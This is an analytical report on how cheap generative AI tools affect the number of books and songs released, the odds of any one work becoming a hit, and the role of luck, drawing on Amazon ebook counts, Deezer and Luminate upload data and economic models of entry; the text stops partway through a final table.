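# Cheap generative tools, the number of creative works and the odds of a hit

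## What counts as a hit, as odds and as luck

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a written request. It has made books, songs, pictures and films much cheaper to produce, and people now release far more of some of them. The economists Reimers and Waldfogel counted ebooks on Amazon and found that monthly releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025 (*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, 2026). Audiences have no more hours in the day than before. What happens to the chance that any one work succeeds, and does success depend more on luck?

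One common argument holds that the chance falls and that luck grows. It has three premises:

1. Cheaper tools enlarge the pool, meaning all the works released into a market in a given period.
2. A larger pool lowers each work's odds of a hit.
3. A larger pool makes success more random, so that luck decides more of who wins.

*Dream machine*, a 2026 paper on the creative economy, treats falling costs as a great levelling, because independent filmmakers can generate photorealistic sets, digital extras and storyboards for a tiny fraction of the old price. But everyone else can do the same. Catovic (2026), in *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets*, makes this argument formally for software builders. The number of builders can grow almost without limit while users' attention can't, so average returns fall and a few products take most of the total. The analyst Doug Shapiro gives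 the fullest statement about media in Every's *Power Laws Have More Power Than You Think* (2023). He expects huge hits to persist however much content there is, and to be "increasingly random". He attributes this to the audience's behaviour and not to the number of works alone: people who face too much choice copy one another, and copying magnifies early luck.

According to the saturation counterargument, audiences had run out of attention long before generative AI arrived, and most songs, books and videos already went unnoticed. On this view, most added works will also go unnoticed and change little for the works that people do find.

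Both camps accept that attention is scarce, but they disagree about how much of it the extra works will take. Media, unlike some other sectors, is "fundamentally limited by attention", as Dallas Card writes in *markets for content*.

### Hits, slots and odds

A rank hit is a work that takes one of a limited number of top positions, or slots. The Billboard Hot 100, for example, has ranked the 100 most popular songs in the United States every week since August 1958, and it has 100 slots whether musicians release a thousand songs or a million. A threshold hit is a work that passes a fixed level, such as 10,000 copies sold or a million plays, and no rule limits how many works can do that at once.

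Even with a fixed number of chart places, the number of songs that chart each year depends on how long each one stays. The Hot 100 has 5,200 places to fill in a 52-week year. If every song stayed ten weeks, about 520 songs would chart in a year; if every song stayed twenty, only 260 would. Lech, Lehmann and Juul (2024), in *Is it getting harder to make a hit?*, found that the average stay had climbed to about 20 weeks by the mid-2000s, twice the figure for early 1959, and has since dropped back. Songs that reach number one last three times as long as they did in the 1960s, while songs in the lowest places are replaced faster than ever. Someone who counts a single week at number 98 as a hit will therefore find a different trend from someone who counts only number ones.

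The odds of a hit are the probability either that a work becomes a hit or that a creator has one. The two need to be distinguished because a novelist who releases ten books a year has ten chances at a hit.

The odds also depend on which kind of hit is meant. An earlier version of the Amazon study, Reimers and Waldfogel's *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), contains an example. Suppose the number of new books doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 and the added books are, on the whole, as appealing as the old ones. The 200th-best book is now as good as the 100th-best was before. A book's odds of a place in the top 100 have halved, from 10 percent to 5 percent, but its odds of reaching the level of appeal that one book in ten used to reach are still 10 percent. If a hit means selling a certain number of copies, the odds are between 5 and 10 percent, or lower, because twice as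 many good books now share the same readers. How far sales per book fall depends on how many people keep entering. Catovic calculates this by assuming that people enter until the average entrant only breaks even.

Dilution is a fall in earnings or attention per work that occurs because the number of works grows faster than demand. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) reports that titles with substantial AI text are arriving faster than revenue is growing, and that individual books earn less. Dilution describes the average work, though, and a hit is by definition far from average.

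The saturation counterargument uses one more term, the effective pool, which is the number of works with each weighted by its chance of being noticed. Most of the dispute about odds is about how much weight to give the works that AI tools add. Suppose that listeners are sure to notice 10,000 of a month's new songs, which labels promote, and that another 100,000 songs each have a 1 in 100 chance. The pool is 110,000 songs and the effective pool is 11,000. If AI tools then add 200,000 songs, also with a 1 in 100 chance each, the pool nearly triples to 310,000, while the effective pool grows by 18 percent to 13,000. If the added songs had the same chance as the promoted ones, the effective pool would grow to 211,000.

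### Skewed sales and power laws

Sales of creative works are nearly always skewed, with a few works selling enormously and most selling little. The table compares two invented markets, each with ten works and total sales of 2,929 copies.

| Rank of the work | Copies sold, fairly even market | Copies sold, power-law market |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 325 | 500 |
| 3 | 313 | 333 |
| 4 | 303 | 250 |
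| 5 | 296 | 200 |
| 6 | 290 | 167 |
| 7 | 283 | 143 |
| 8 | 273 | 125 |
| 9 | 261 | 111 |
| 10 | 245 | 100 |

Works in both markets sell 293 copies on average. A typical work sells that many in the even market, but seven out of ten works in the power-law market sell fewer.

A power law is a particular kind of skew. In the table, sales equal 1,000 divided by rank, so each doubling of the rank halves sales, from 1,000 to 500, 250 and 125. The general form is sales = C × rank^(−c), where C is the sales of the top work and c sets how steeply sales fall. In the table c is 1. If c were 2, the second work would sell 250 copies and the top work would take about 65 percent of total sales instead of 34. Taking logarithms gives log(sales) = log(C) − c × log(rank), which is a straight line, so analysts often plot sales against rank on logarithmic scales and look for a straight line.

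Researchers don't always find a power law. *The Dynamics of Book Sales* reports a relation close to one among better-selling books, although sales at the top ranks fluctuate more than a power law would suggest. Shapiro's plot of Spotify's biggest songs bends after about the hundredth song. Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019), in *Success and luck in creative careers*, found that success in film, music and books follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of sales or plays forms a bell curve. This distribution is also heavily skewed, but it allows fewer gigantic hits than a power law does. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that recent work has questioned how widespread power laws are, so it is safer to claim only that success is very unequal.

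Concentration is the share of all sales or plays that goes to the few most successful works. The top work has 12 percent in the even market and 34 percent in the power-law market. A fixed number of works is a better measure here than a fixed percentage. If ninety works that sell nothing are added to the power-law market, the top work still has 34 percent, but the "top 10 percent" now means ten works instead of one, and its share rises from 34 percent to 100 even though no work's sales have changed. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret over time Catovic's figure for the American App Store, where the top 1 percent of publishers that earn money take about 94 percent of revenue.

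### Luck and randomness

Luck is anything besides a work's appeal and its maker's skill that affects the work's success, such as a quiet release week or an early listener with a million followers. The luck share is the part of the variation in success that is due to luck.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, give this an exact form. They use "skill" broadly, for any stable quality of a work or its maker, appeal included. Write S for success and Q for skill. Then

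F = (average variance of S among works with the same Q) ÷ (variance of S among all works)

In a market of four books, two strong ones sell 90 and 70 copies, and two weak ones sell 30 and 10. The variance around the overall average of 50 is 1,000. Within each pair, both books are 10 copies from the pair's average, so the variance is 100. F is the second variance divided by the first, or 0.1, which means luck accounts for a tenth of the variation. F ranges from 0, when skill explains all the variation, to 1, when luck does. The quantity 1 − F is R², the share of variation that a perfect forecaster could explain.

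The randomness of success is how poorly anyone can predict it from what they know about a work and its maker before release. Because real forecasters are imperfect, it includes ignorance as well as luck. Martin and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter users would share a post, using a very large body of data on users, content and past performance. Their best models explained less than half the variance. The definition excludes information from after release because it comes too late to affect what gets made. A film's opening weekend, for example, is a good guide to its total takings, but the film is already finished.

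Janosov and colleagues attribute around half of the variation in success in creative careers to luck. They model each work's success as a constant for its maker multiplied by a random draw for that work, then measure the share of the variation (in logarithms) that comes from the draws. That share is 0.546 for book authors and 0.507 for classical and hip-hop musicians. These figures seem too high as estimates of luck in the strict sense, because the draw also includes the merit of the individual work. The method classes *Casablanca* as a lucky draw because its director, Michael Curtiz, has a modest constant, but perhaps it was simply a better film. There is also an error in the other direction. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, point out that a maker's constant can reflect visibility and position as much as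 ability, and some of that may have begun as luck.

Ibrahim and Zaki also looked at whether the weight of the stable personal factor changed after the release of ChatGPT among programmers who publish software packages. After allowing for ageing careers, they estimated a shift of +0.03, with a 95 percent interval from −0.22 to +0.23. They detected no change, but given that interval, the true change could still be fairly large. They also followed the same people throughout, so their estimate excludes the newcomers who enlarge a pool.

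### Three changes that people run together

Lower odds, higher concentration and greater randomness sound like three descriptions of one misfortune. They can occur separately.

If a lottery with one prize grows from 100 tickets to 1,000, each ticket's odds fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. Concentration doesn't change, because one ticket still takes everything. The lottery is also no more random, because the luck share is still 1. A person who bets on a single ticket will be wrong more often, but that is just another way of saying that the odds are lower.

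Suppose one known runner always wins a race, and the winner gets the whole purse. Concentration is then as high as it can be, and everybody can name the winner in advance. If the field grows from ten runners to a hundred, the average runner's odds drop from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, but none of the original ten is worse off, because the champion was certain to win and the other nine never had a chance. An average can fall merely because hopeless entrants have joined, which is roughly the saturation counterargument about music and books.

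The table above illustrates the other two cases. In the first, only concentration changes. Everyone knows the order of the ten works beforehand, and sales move from the even column to the power-law column. The top work's share nearly triples, but every work keeps its rank and every forecast of the order stays correct. In the second case, only randomness changes. The sales figures are still those in the power-law column, but a random draw assigns them to the works. The top seller still takes 34 percent and the average odds of first place are still 1 in 10, but a work's appeal no longer helps predict its sales.

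Some causes affect both how unequal success is and how predictable it is. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts had 14,341 people download unfamiliar songs and let some of them see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made success more unequal and less predictable, which the researchers could find only by measuring the two separately.

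Arguments about AI often distinguish less carefully between concentration and luck. Shapiro charts cinema tickets, Netflix series, Spotify streams and subscriptions on Patreon (a site where fans pay creators directly). All four charts measure concentration. Shapiro's claim that luck is growing relies on the song experiment and on reasoning about how people copy one another. That reasoning may well be right, but a steeper sales curve is not evidence for it.

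### "Nobody knows"

The view that no one can foresee a hit is much older than generative AI. The economist Richard Caves made it a basic property of the creative industries and called it "nobody knows anything", after the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about Hollywood. In *Organization of Arts and Entertainment Industries*, Caves (2006) says more precisely that what buyers will pay for a creative work remains highly uncertain until its makers have spent all the money and shown buyers the finished work.

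This claim is weaker than the slogan, because Caves thinks forecasting has some value. Companies spend heavily on it, and sensibly, because when so much money is at stake, choosing projects even slightly better is worth a lot. In this report's terms, randomness is high and the luck share is below 1.

The principle also has two parts, uncertain demand and costs that nobody can recover, and cheap tools directly reduce the costs. If a song cost almost nothing to make, its maker can release it and see how it does, with little to lose. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that if nobody can pick winners beforehand, more attempts should produce more good books, including some that would never have seemed worth the expense. But if AI mainly adds books with low appeal and little variation among them, few will come near the top.

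Economists in this literature often measure a work's "quality" by how many people use it. In the January 2026 version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel wrote of "quality (appeal)" and measured it mainly by the number of people who had rated a book on Amazon, adjusted to make older and newer books comparable. The later version has the word "Usage" in its title. Works released in the same period and compared over the same length of time after release form a release cohort.

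Usage is a reasonable guide to what readers get out of a market, but as a measure of merit it already includes luck. A book that an influential reader happened to pick up gets more ratings and so counts as a better book. Better books will then always appear to succeed, because they were judged better by their usage. Salganik and colleagues avoided this problem by having one group of listeners choose without seeing anyone else's choices and using that group's favourites as the measure of quality, but Amazon and Spotify have no such group.

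## Whether cheaper tools bring more works to market

Cheaper tools might not bring more works to market, even though people usually make more of a thing when it costs less. A novelist who drafts twice as fast could publish the same number of novels and work fewer hours, and a producer could switch to AI vocals without releasing any more songs.

### Entry as a decision

Reimers and Waldfogel treat each new book as a decision to enter a market. A would-be author compares the cost of creating the book with the expected benefit, which includes revenue and any other satisfaction the author gets from it, and goes ahead if the benefit is greater. Write V for the expected benefit, M for the cost of making the book, and P for promotion and all other costs. The author releases the book if

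V > M + P

If new tools cut the cost of making a book from M to M′, they add the books whose expected benefit V lies between M′ + P and M + P, where P is the cost of promotion. Suppose 1,000 people each have an idea for a book that would take $4,000 worth of time and money to write and $1,000 to promote. A hundred of them expect a benefit of more than $5,000, so a hundred books come out. Another 150 expect between $2,000 and $5,000. If AI cuts the cost of writing to $1,000, those 150 people release their books too, and the total rises to 250. If only ten people had been in that range, the same saving would have added only ten books, so a large fall in cost doesn't guarantee a large rise in releases.

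Generative tools mainly cut M, the cost of drafting, recording and rendering. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, AI assistance cut the time people took on writing tasks by about 40 percent. One website offers would-be authors a complete book in under half an hour. In music, typical AI assistance includes mastering, arranging, drafting lyrics and separating a voice from an old recording, according to the data company Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026). Song generators such as Suno turn a written description into a finished track.

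The tools reduce P much less. They can write an advertisement but not pay for its placement, and they can't supply readers who have waited two years for an author's next book. Makers still spend time choosing among drafts, checking them and fixing them. Reimers and Waldfogel cite research in which, when errors had serious consequences or were hard to spot, checking cancelled out the time saved. In the example above, someone who expects a benefit of $500 would stay out of the market even if writing were free, because promotion still costs $1,000.

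Promotion is optional, though, and a person who uploads a book without promoting it has almost no costs besides making it. If making it is also nearly free, a few dollars or the pleasure of having an author page is enough reward. Under the entry rule, cheap tools should therefore bring in a great many works that nobody promotes. As the number of works grows, expected revenue per work should fall and discourage further entry, but this matters little to people who weren't publishing for the money.

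Generative tools haven't lowered costs for people who won't use them. In a 2025 survey of 1,229 authors that Reimers and Waldfogel report, 45 percent used AI to help with their work and 48 percent neither used it nor planned to. More than three quarters of the non-users thought using AI was unethical. But 96 percent of those surveyed had begun publishing by 2023, so the survey is a poor guide to newcomers, whom cheap tools should attract most.

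### Books

Reimers and Waldfogel count about 100,000 new ebooks a month on Amazon from 2020 to mid-2022. The number rose through 2023 and 2024 and then more steeply in 2025, passing 300,000 a month late in the year. Travel, self-help and computing were among the categories that grew most. In the fastest-growing category, the busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many releases as the busiest month of 2022.

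Reimers and Waldfogel obtained these numbers by searching Amazon for English-language Kindle books, one month and one category at a time. Amazon rounds large results to the nearest 10,000, so for the seven largest categories they added up the results for 148 subcategories instead. Rounding could hardly have produced a tripling. Withdrawn books are a more serious concern, because a search finds only books still on sale. If many older titles had disappeared, the counts for the early months would be too low. But then the count would probably also have risen between 2020 and 2022, and it was roughly flat.

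Publishers Weekly's *Book Output Topped 4 Million in 2025* (2026) reports figures from Bowker, the company that issues ISBNs (the standard numbers that identify books) in the United States. The number of self-published books with ISBNs rose 38.7 percent in 2025, from 2.5 million to more than 3.5 million, while traditional publishers' output grew 6.6 percent, to 642,242. Holloway, news editor at the Alliance of Independent Authors, notes that self-published titles make up nearly the whole increase. That fits the entry rule, since a publishing house also has to consider its editors, budgets and reputation, which makes the cost of drafting a smaller part of its decision.

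But self-publishing was growing long before ChatGPT. The earlier figures in this table come from Price's *Bowker Releases New Report/Data About Self-Publishing* (2016), BookBrowse (2018) and Publishers Weekly's *Self-Publishing Is Thriving, According to Bowker Report* (2023). Bowker's definitions vary a little from year to year, so small differences between years are not meaningful.

| Year | Self-published ISBNs, United States |
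|---|---|
| 2010 | 152,978 |
| 2015 | 727,125 |
| 2017 | 1,009,188 |
| 2018 | 1,551,391 |
| 2021 | about 2.3 million |
| 2024 | about 2.5 million |
| 2025 | more than 3.5 million |

Between 2010 and 2015 the count grew by an average of 37 percent a year, almost exactly the rate for 2025, so a jump of that size does not prove that AI caused it. The 2025 jump did, however, follow several flat years. The 2021 figure was 15 percent below that for 2020, which implies about 2.7 million in 2020, more than in 2024. The earlier boom also supports the general premise that cheaper tools bring more works to market. After Amazon opened its Kindle store in November 2007 and made it much cheaper to distribute a book, many more people published one.

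Official records up to 2024 show no AI boom in books. Reimers and Waldfogel report that American copyright registrations for the relevant class of literary works were 152,000 in 2020 and 156,000 in 2024, with ups and downs in between. New books in Bowker's Books in Print database fell from 2.74 million in 2023 to 2.37 million in 2024, while Amazon's ebook releases were rising.

The likely explanation is that these records miss most of the books in question. Self-publishers often skip both copyright registration and ISBNs, and ebooks released through Amazon's publishing programme carry Amazon's identifiers, as Publishers Weekly's *Self-Published ISBNs Hit 786,935 in 2016* explains. ISBNs also count editions, so a novel in hardback, paperback and audio counts three times. Reimers and Waldfogel concluded that the influx was largely digital and centred on Amazon. They had ISBN figures only up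 to 2024, and the 2025 jump suggests that the influx has since spread, although Bowker's series don't match well enough to be sure. For 2024, the Books in Print total is 2.37 million books, while the figures in Publishers Weekly add up to 3.1 million.

### Music

Evidence about AI is more direct in music, because some streaming services test the audio. The French service Deezer introduced a detector for fully AI-generated tracks in January 2025 and found about 10,000 a day, a tenth of everything it received (Music Business Worldwide's *10,000 AI tracks uploaded daily to Deezer, platform reveals*). In April, Deezer (2025) reported more than 20,000 a day. The count passed 30,000 in September (Deezer's *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated*, 2025) and 50,000 in November, or 34 percent of the music delivered (Deezer, 2025). Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges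 on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* gives the figures for January and April 2026.

Dividing each count of AI tracks by its share gives the total number of tracks delivered, and subtracting the AI tracks gives the number of other tracks. In April 2026, for example, 75,000 AI tracks were 44 percent of about 170,000, which leaves about 95,000 others.

| Date | AI tracks a day | AI share | All tracks a day | Not detected as AI |
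|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 111,000 | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 107,000 | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 147,000 | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 154,000 | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 170,000 | 95,000 |

AI uploads averaged 90,000 a day in June 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). The share in the title applies only to peak days, so it can't go in the table. If other uploads had stayed at 95,000 a day, AI's average share in June would have been just under 49 percent, which is consistent with passing half on the busiest days.

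Apart from September, the last column stays between 90,000 and 97,000. The September dip may be mostly rounding, since Deezer said "over 30,000". If the true number was 35,000, the remainder would be 90,000. AI tracks therefore seem to have added to other uploads more than they replaced them. Other markets can differ. Reimers and Waldfogel note that in an image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI tools increased entry but sharply displaced images made without AI.

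A flat column doesn't rule out replacement either, because other uploads might have grown without AI. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026) that tracks with some AI assistance remain harder to detect, so "not detected as AI" is a broader category than "made without AI". The last column may well include tracks by musicians who sing over a generated backing track, and there could be more of these each month.

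According to Deezer, its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At current volumes, that means about 180 missed tracks and fewer than ten false alarms a day. Error rates are probably higher for new generators that the detector hasn't learned to recognise, and better detection could explain part of the rise in detected AI tracks since January 2025. Missed tracks don't distort the column of totals, however, because each total is the AI count divided by the AI share. If the detector catches only half of all AI tracks, both figures are halved and the total is still correct. That total rose by about 70 percent in fifteen months.

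Other detectors give lower but still large shares. Oliver Schusser of Apple Music said in April 2026 that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI" (AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening*), when Deezer's share was 44 percent. The music platform SubmitHub ran its own detector on more than a million songs released in July 2026 and classed 23.2 percent as entirely AI-generated and another 15.3 percent as AI material that people had modified (Kielty 2026, *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds*). A million songs is about a sixth of what Deezer seems to receive in a month, so the two may be testing different music. SubmitHub also found that submitters had labeled 31 percent of the AI-generated songs as not AI-generated, which is a good reason not to rely on declarations.

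AI tracks have kept arriving since the summer. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, puts Deezer's running total at more than 42 million AI tracks by mid-October 2026. Deezer had detected 13.4 million in 2025, which leaves about 28.6 million for the first nine and a half months of 2026. That is roughly 100,000 a day, more than any daily average Deezer has published. The rate may be this high because the running total includes older tracks that the detector found in the catalogue, or human tracks on albums that Deezer tagged as a whole.

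### A 7 percent rise or a much larger one

Luminate's *Year-End Music Report* describes much slower growth. Streaming services received an average of 106,000 new tracks a day in 2025, up 7 percent from 99,000 in 2024. Luminate identifies tracks by ISRC, a code that belongs to a single recording. All the growth came from outside the major labels, whose share of deliveries fell from 8 percent to 3.8 percent.

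Luminate's total of 106,000 tracks a day in 2025 is hard to reconcile with Deezer's figures, which imply 147,000 a day by November 2025 on that service alone. The conflict also affects whether AI tracks appear to add to other music or replace it. Deezer counted 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025, or about 37,000 a day. Subtracting those from Luminate's total leaves 69,000 other tracks a day, compared with at least 89,000 in 2024 if AI tracks numbered at most 10,000 a day that year. Luminate's totals therefore imply that other music fell by more than a fifth, whereas the number of non-AI tracks implied by Deezer's own figures hardly changed.

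Timing explains part of the gap, because Luminate's figure is an average over a year and Deezer's biggest increase came near the end of it. But Deezer's average for 2025 was still around 127,000.

Luminate's figure for daily deliveries may also leave out tracks that services later deleted. It is close to the 104,000 a day implied by Luminate's reported "net" growth of 37.9 million recordings. Spotify alone removed more than 75 million "spammy" tracks in 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). If the daily figure excludes deleted tracks, it understates how much people uploaded.

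Luminate's totals don't agree with one another, either. Radio Facts reports that Luminate's count of all available tracks rose from 202 million in 2024 to 253 million in 2025. This increase of 51 million, or about 140,000 a day, is much nearer to Deezer's numbers. Luminate may have changed which older recordings it includes, which could explain the difference. It is also possible that Deezer counts a song twice when two distributors deliver it, while Luminate counts the song's code once. Luminate's 7 percent seems too weak to show that AI has barely enlarged the pool, but Deezer's growth rate may not hold for the whole industry.

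Luminate's 2026 midyear report refers to "an unprecedented volume of independent track releases" but gives no daily number with that phrase. It attributes the volume to lower barriers to digital distribution, not specifically to AI.

### How much of the growth is due to AI

Nobody can observe how many works people would have released without AI, so the main evidence for books is timing. Amazon releases were flat until mid-2022, ChatGPT came out that November, and releases then tripled. Reimers and Waldfogel add that Google searches for AI writing tools rose over the same period, as did releases of books that users of the review site Goodreads list as "AI slop". These lists rely on readers' guesses, but they are consistent with the other evidence.

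The differences between categories are weaker evidence of AI's effect on the number of releases than they seem. Reimers and Waldfogel class a category as highly exposed to AI if its releases grew especially fast. That is a reasonable way to study how the influx affected quality, but it can't show that AI caused the influx, because it assumes that AI did. An independent measure of exposure, such as how well AI writes each genre, would make a better test.

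By a rough calculation, if Amazon releases had grown by 10 percent a year after mid-2022 without AI, they would have reached nearly 140,000 a month by late 2025, about 160,000 short of the actual figure. For ordinary growth to explain the whole tripling, releases would have had to grow by about 38 percent a year. Self-publishing did grow that fast in the early 2010s, when distribution became cheap, so it isn't impossible. But no comparable change in distribution is known to have occurred in late 2022, and AI is the obvious candidate to explain the increase.

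In music, the detectors can identify which tracks are AI-generated, but many of those tracks aren't meant for listeners. Deezer considers fraud the main reason people upload them. A fraudster uploads tracks, has automated accounts play them and collects the royalties. Because songs are cheap to make, the fraudster can easily spread the plays over so many tracks that none stands out. For these uploads, V in the entry rule is the expected royalty from fake plays, which doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the music.

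Deezer found that up to 85 percent of plays of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. This is a share of plays, not tracks, so the share of tracks uploaded for fraud may be different. Many AI tracks may be sincere efforts that nobody has played. Deezer also sells its detector to other companies, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. In the worst case, where 85 percent of the AI tracks in the table are fraudulent, the remaining uploads grew from 91,500 a day in January 2025 to about 106,000 in April 2026, a rise of 16 percent instead of 70. The fraudulent tracks are still part of the pool, since somebody released them, but they add almost nothing to the effective pool.

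## What a larger pool does to the odds of each work

Monthly ebook releases on Amazon have tripled, so the average book now has a third of its old odds of reaching a top 100. That figure can be far off for other kinds of hit, and for books that readers were always more likely to find.

### A fixed number of slots

Suppose N works compete on equal terms for k slots. The odds of a rank hit are then

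odds per work = k ÷ N

With 100 slots and 10,000 works, each work has a 1 in 100 chance of getting one. If the pool triples to 30,000, the chance falls to 1 in 300.

The average falls by this much even if some works have better chances than others. Exactly 100 of the 30,000 works get a place, whichever they are, so the odds still average 1 in 300. Differences between works affect only how the fall is divided among them. For rank hits, the second premise is therefore true on average by arithmetic alone, but an author can't learn anything about a particular book from that arithmetic.

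The formula also takes the size of the pool as given, although worse odds should discourage some people from entering.

### Entry until a new work only breaks even

Catovic's assumption about software, that people keep entering until the average entrant only breaks even, gives the pool a stopping point. Let V now stand for the value of one hit, and let c be the full cost of making and promoting one work. Releasing a work pays as long as its odds times V exceed c. Each release lowers the odds a little for everyone, and entry stops when

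odds × V = c, or odds = c ÷ V

Since the odds also equal k ÷ N, the pool settles at N = kV ÷ c. The table shows the result for a market with 100 slots where a hit is worth $1,000,000.

| Cost per work | Odds of a hit | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 200 | 20,000 |
| $3,000 | 1 in 333 | 33,333 |
| $500 | 1 in 2,000 | 200,000 |

If tools cut the whole cost from $5,000 to $500, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were and the pool grows tenfold. But if $3,000 of the original $5,000 is promotion, which the tools can't cut, the cost stays above $3,000, the odds fall no lower than about 1 in 333, and the pool less than doubles. Amazon's releases have tripled, which suggests that many of the new books come with little promotion.

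The number of places on the chart doesn't affect these odds. If it grew to 200, twice as many works would enter and the odds would still be 1 in 200. A more valuable hit makes the odds worse because it attracts more entrants. If a hit were worth $2,000,000, the odds would fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400.

Lower odds also don't make the average entrant poorer. Whether each work costs $5,000 or $500, entrants spend $100 million in total and win $100 million. People whose costs haven't fallen lose out, because an author who still spends $5,000 on a book when everyone else spends $500 gets a chance worth only $500. This could apply to many authors, since nearly half of those in the 2025 survey neither used AI nor planned to.

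The odds can fall below c ÷ V if people enter for reasons besides money. An author who gets $400 worth of pleasure from publishing needs only $100 of expected revenue to cover a $500 cost, so entry continues until the odds are 1 in 10,000. Overoptimism has a similar effect. *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets* reports experiments in which a winner-take-all prize drew substantially more entrants than a game with the same expected payoff. The paper found no support for three common explanations, including the joy of winning, and proposes one based on cumulative prospect theory, in which people give small probabilities too much weight. If entrants act as though their odds were twice what they are, they keep entering until the true odds are half of c ÷ V, and on average they lose half of what they spend.

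Using a single V is a simplification, because a book at the same rank sells far more copies in some categories than in others. In the January version of their study, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that a book ranked 100th in its category and month sells an average of 2,291 copies over five years, but the median is 686. The formula also sets no limit on the number of works when c is zero, which is roughly how Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, arrives at an oversupply of AI content.

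### More draws from the urn

If a hit is any work that passes a fixed threshold, rather than one that places in a top 100, the number of hits can grow. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2018), in *Quality Predictability and the Welfare Benefits from New Products*, studied this in music, where digital technology made songs much cheaper to record and distribute. The number of new releases tripled between 2000 and 2008, even though revenue from recorded music was collapsing. They compare the fall in costs to taking more draws from an urn of possible songs.

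How many hits the extra works add depends on how well people can predict which works will succeed. Suppose record companies could release 200 albums, of which four would earn $100,000 each and the rest nothing. Nobody knows which four, so the companies expect each album to earn $2,000. They would release none of the albums if each cost $5,000 to release, but all 200 if each cost $1,000, so the lower cost would add four hits. Companies that could identify those four in advance would have released them at either cost, and the lower cost would have added no hits.

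Aguiar and Waldfogel applied this reasoning to songs released in the United States in 2011. They predicted each song's appeal from facts available before release, such as the artist's past sales and the identity of the label. These predictions explained 32 percent of the variation in appeal. They then removed the two thirds of the year's songs with the lowest predicted appeal, as a stand-in for the songs that higher costs would have kept out. They estimated that listeners would lose $10.09 million in benefit. When they instead removed the two thirds with the lowest actual appeal, the estimated loss was only $0.51 million. Evidently, people liked many of the songs with low predicted appeal.

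The gap between these losses, a factor of nearly 20, depends heavily on how good the forecasts are. When Aguiar and Waldfogel artificially improved their predictions until they explained 43 percent of the variation, the factor fell to 7.6. Record labels have heard the songs, so they probably forecast better than a statistical model without that information, and 20 may be too high. The direction of the result seems more certain than its size. Aguiar and Waldfogel also note that new artists and independent labels took a growing share of the best-sellers, so listeners were finding at least some of the unexpected successes.

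Partial foresight also means that costs must fall further to enlarge a pool. If all works had equal prospects and the number of slots were fixed, tripling the pool would require costs to fall to a third. Aguiar and Waldfogel estimate that tripling the number of 2011 songs required the cost per song to fall from about $1,792 to $19, measured against a song's first-year revenue. The drop is so large because the most promising songs come out first, and each further group has lower expected sales than the one before.

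### When a falling average cancels the extra draws

Digital recording made it cheaper to release the songs that people were already writing. Generative AI can also change how good the works are. Reimers and Waldfogel illustrate this with 200,000 works, followed by a million whose average appeal is half a standard deviation lower. Appeal follows a bell curve in both groups. The table gives the expected number of works in each group above various levels of appeal.

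| Level of appeal (standard deviations above the old average) | Works above it, pool of 200,000 | Works above it, pool of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,731 | 66,807 |
| 2 | 4,550 | 6,210 |
| 3 | 270 | 233 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |

The number of fairly good works doubles, while the number of outstanding ones falls. A bell curve thins out faster towards its edge, so a small drop in the average removes a larger share of the best works. To offset a drop of half a standard deviation, the pool must grow 3.7-fold at level 2, 5.8-fold at level 3 and 9.3-fold at level 4. Reimers and Waldfogel describe the 200th-best work as better in the larger pool. With these exact figures it is slightly worse, at 3.04 standard deviations above the original average instead of 3.09, and only works ranked below about 740th are better than those at the same rank in the smaller pool.

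How much the pool must grow to offset a fall in sales per work depends on how sales are distributed. If they follow a power law and every work's sales fall by the same percentage, the growth needed to keep the number of hits constant is the same whatever sales threshold defines a hit. For example, if sales are inversely proportional to rank, doubling the pool while halving every work's sales leaves the number of hits unchanged, whether a hit means a thousand copies or a million.

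In the table, the whole distribution shifts down, as if every author had become worse. If instead the original 200,000 works stay unchanged and 800,000 weaker ones are added, again lowering the overall average by half a standard deviation, the number of works above level 3 rises from 270 to about 385. Extra works can't reduce the number of good ones that already exist, so a falling average means fewer good works only if the people who used to make them produce fewer or worse works.

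Established creators may let the quality of their work slip when they face competition from AI, as they did in an experiment by Chen and colleagues that Reimers and Waldfogel cite. But Goldberg and Lam (2025) found that in an image marketplace where AI displaced other work, the quality and variety of the images on sale still rose.

### Added works with a smaller chance

A work can be as appealing as ever and still lose sales or a chart place to newcomers. How much it loses depends on how strongly they compete. Suppose each old work is joined by a added works, and each added work has w times an old work's chance of a hit. Then

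effective pool = N × (1 + a × w)

and an old work's odds fall to 1 ÷ (1 + a × w) of what they were. If the pool triples, a is 2. If each added work has a tenth of an old one's chance, w is 0.1, and the effective pool grows only 1.2-fold. With 100 slots and 10,000 old works, the odds of a rank hit are as follows.

| | Works | Odds before | Odds after |
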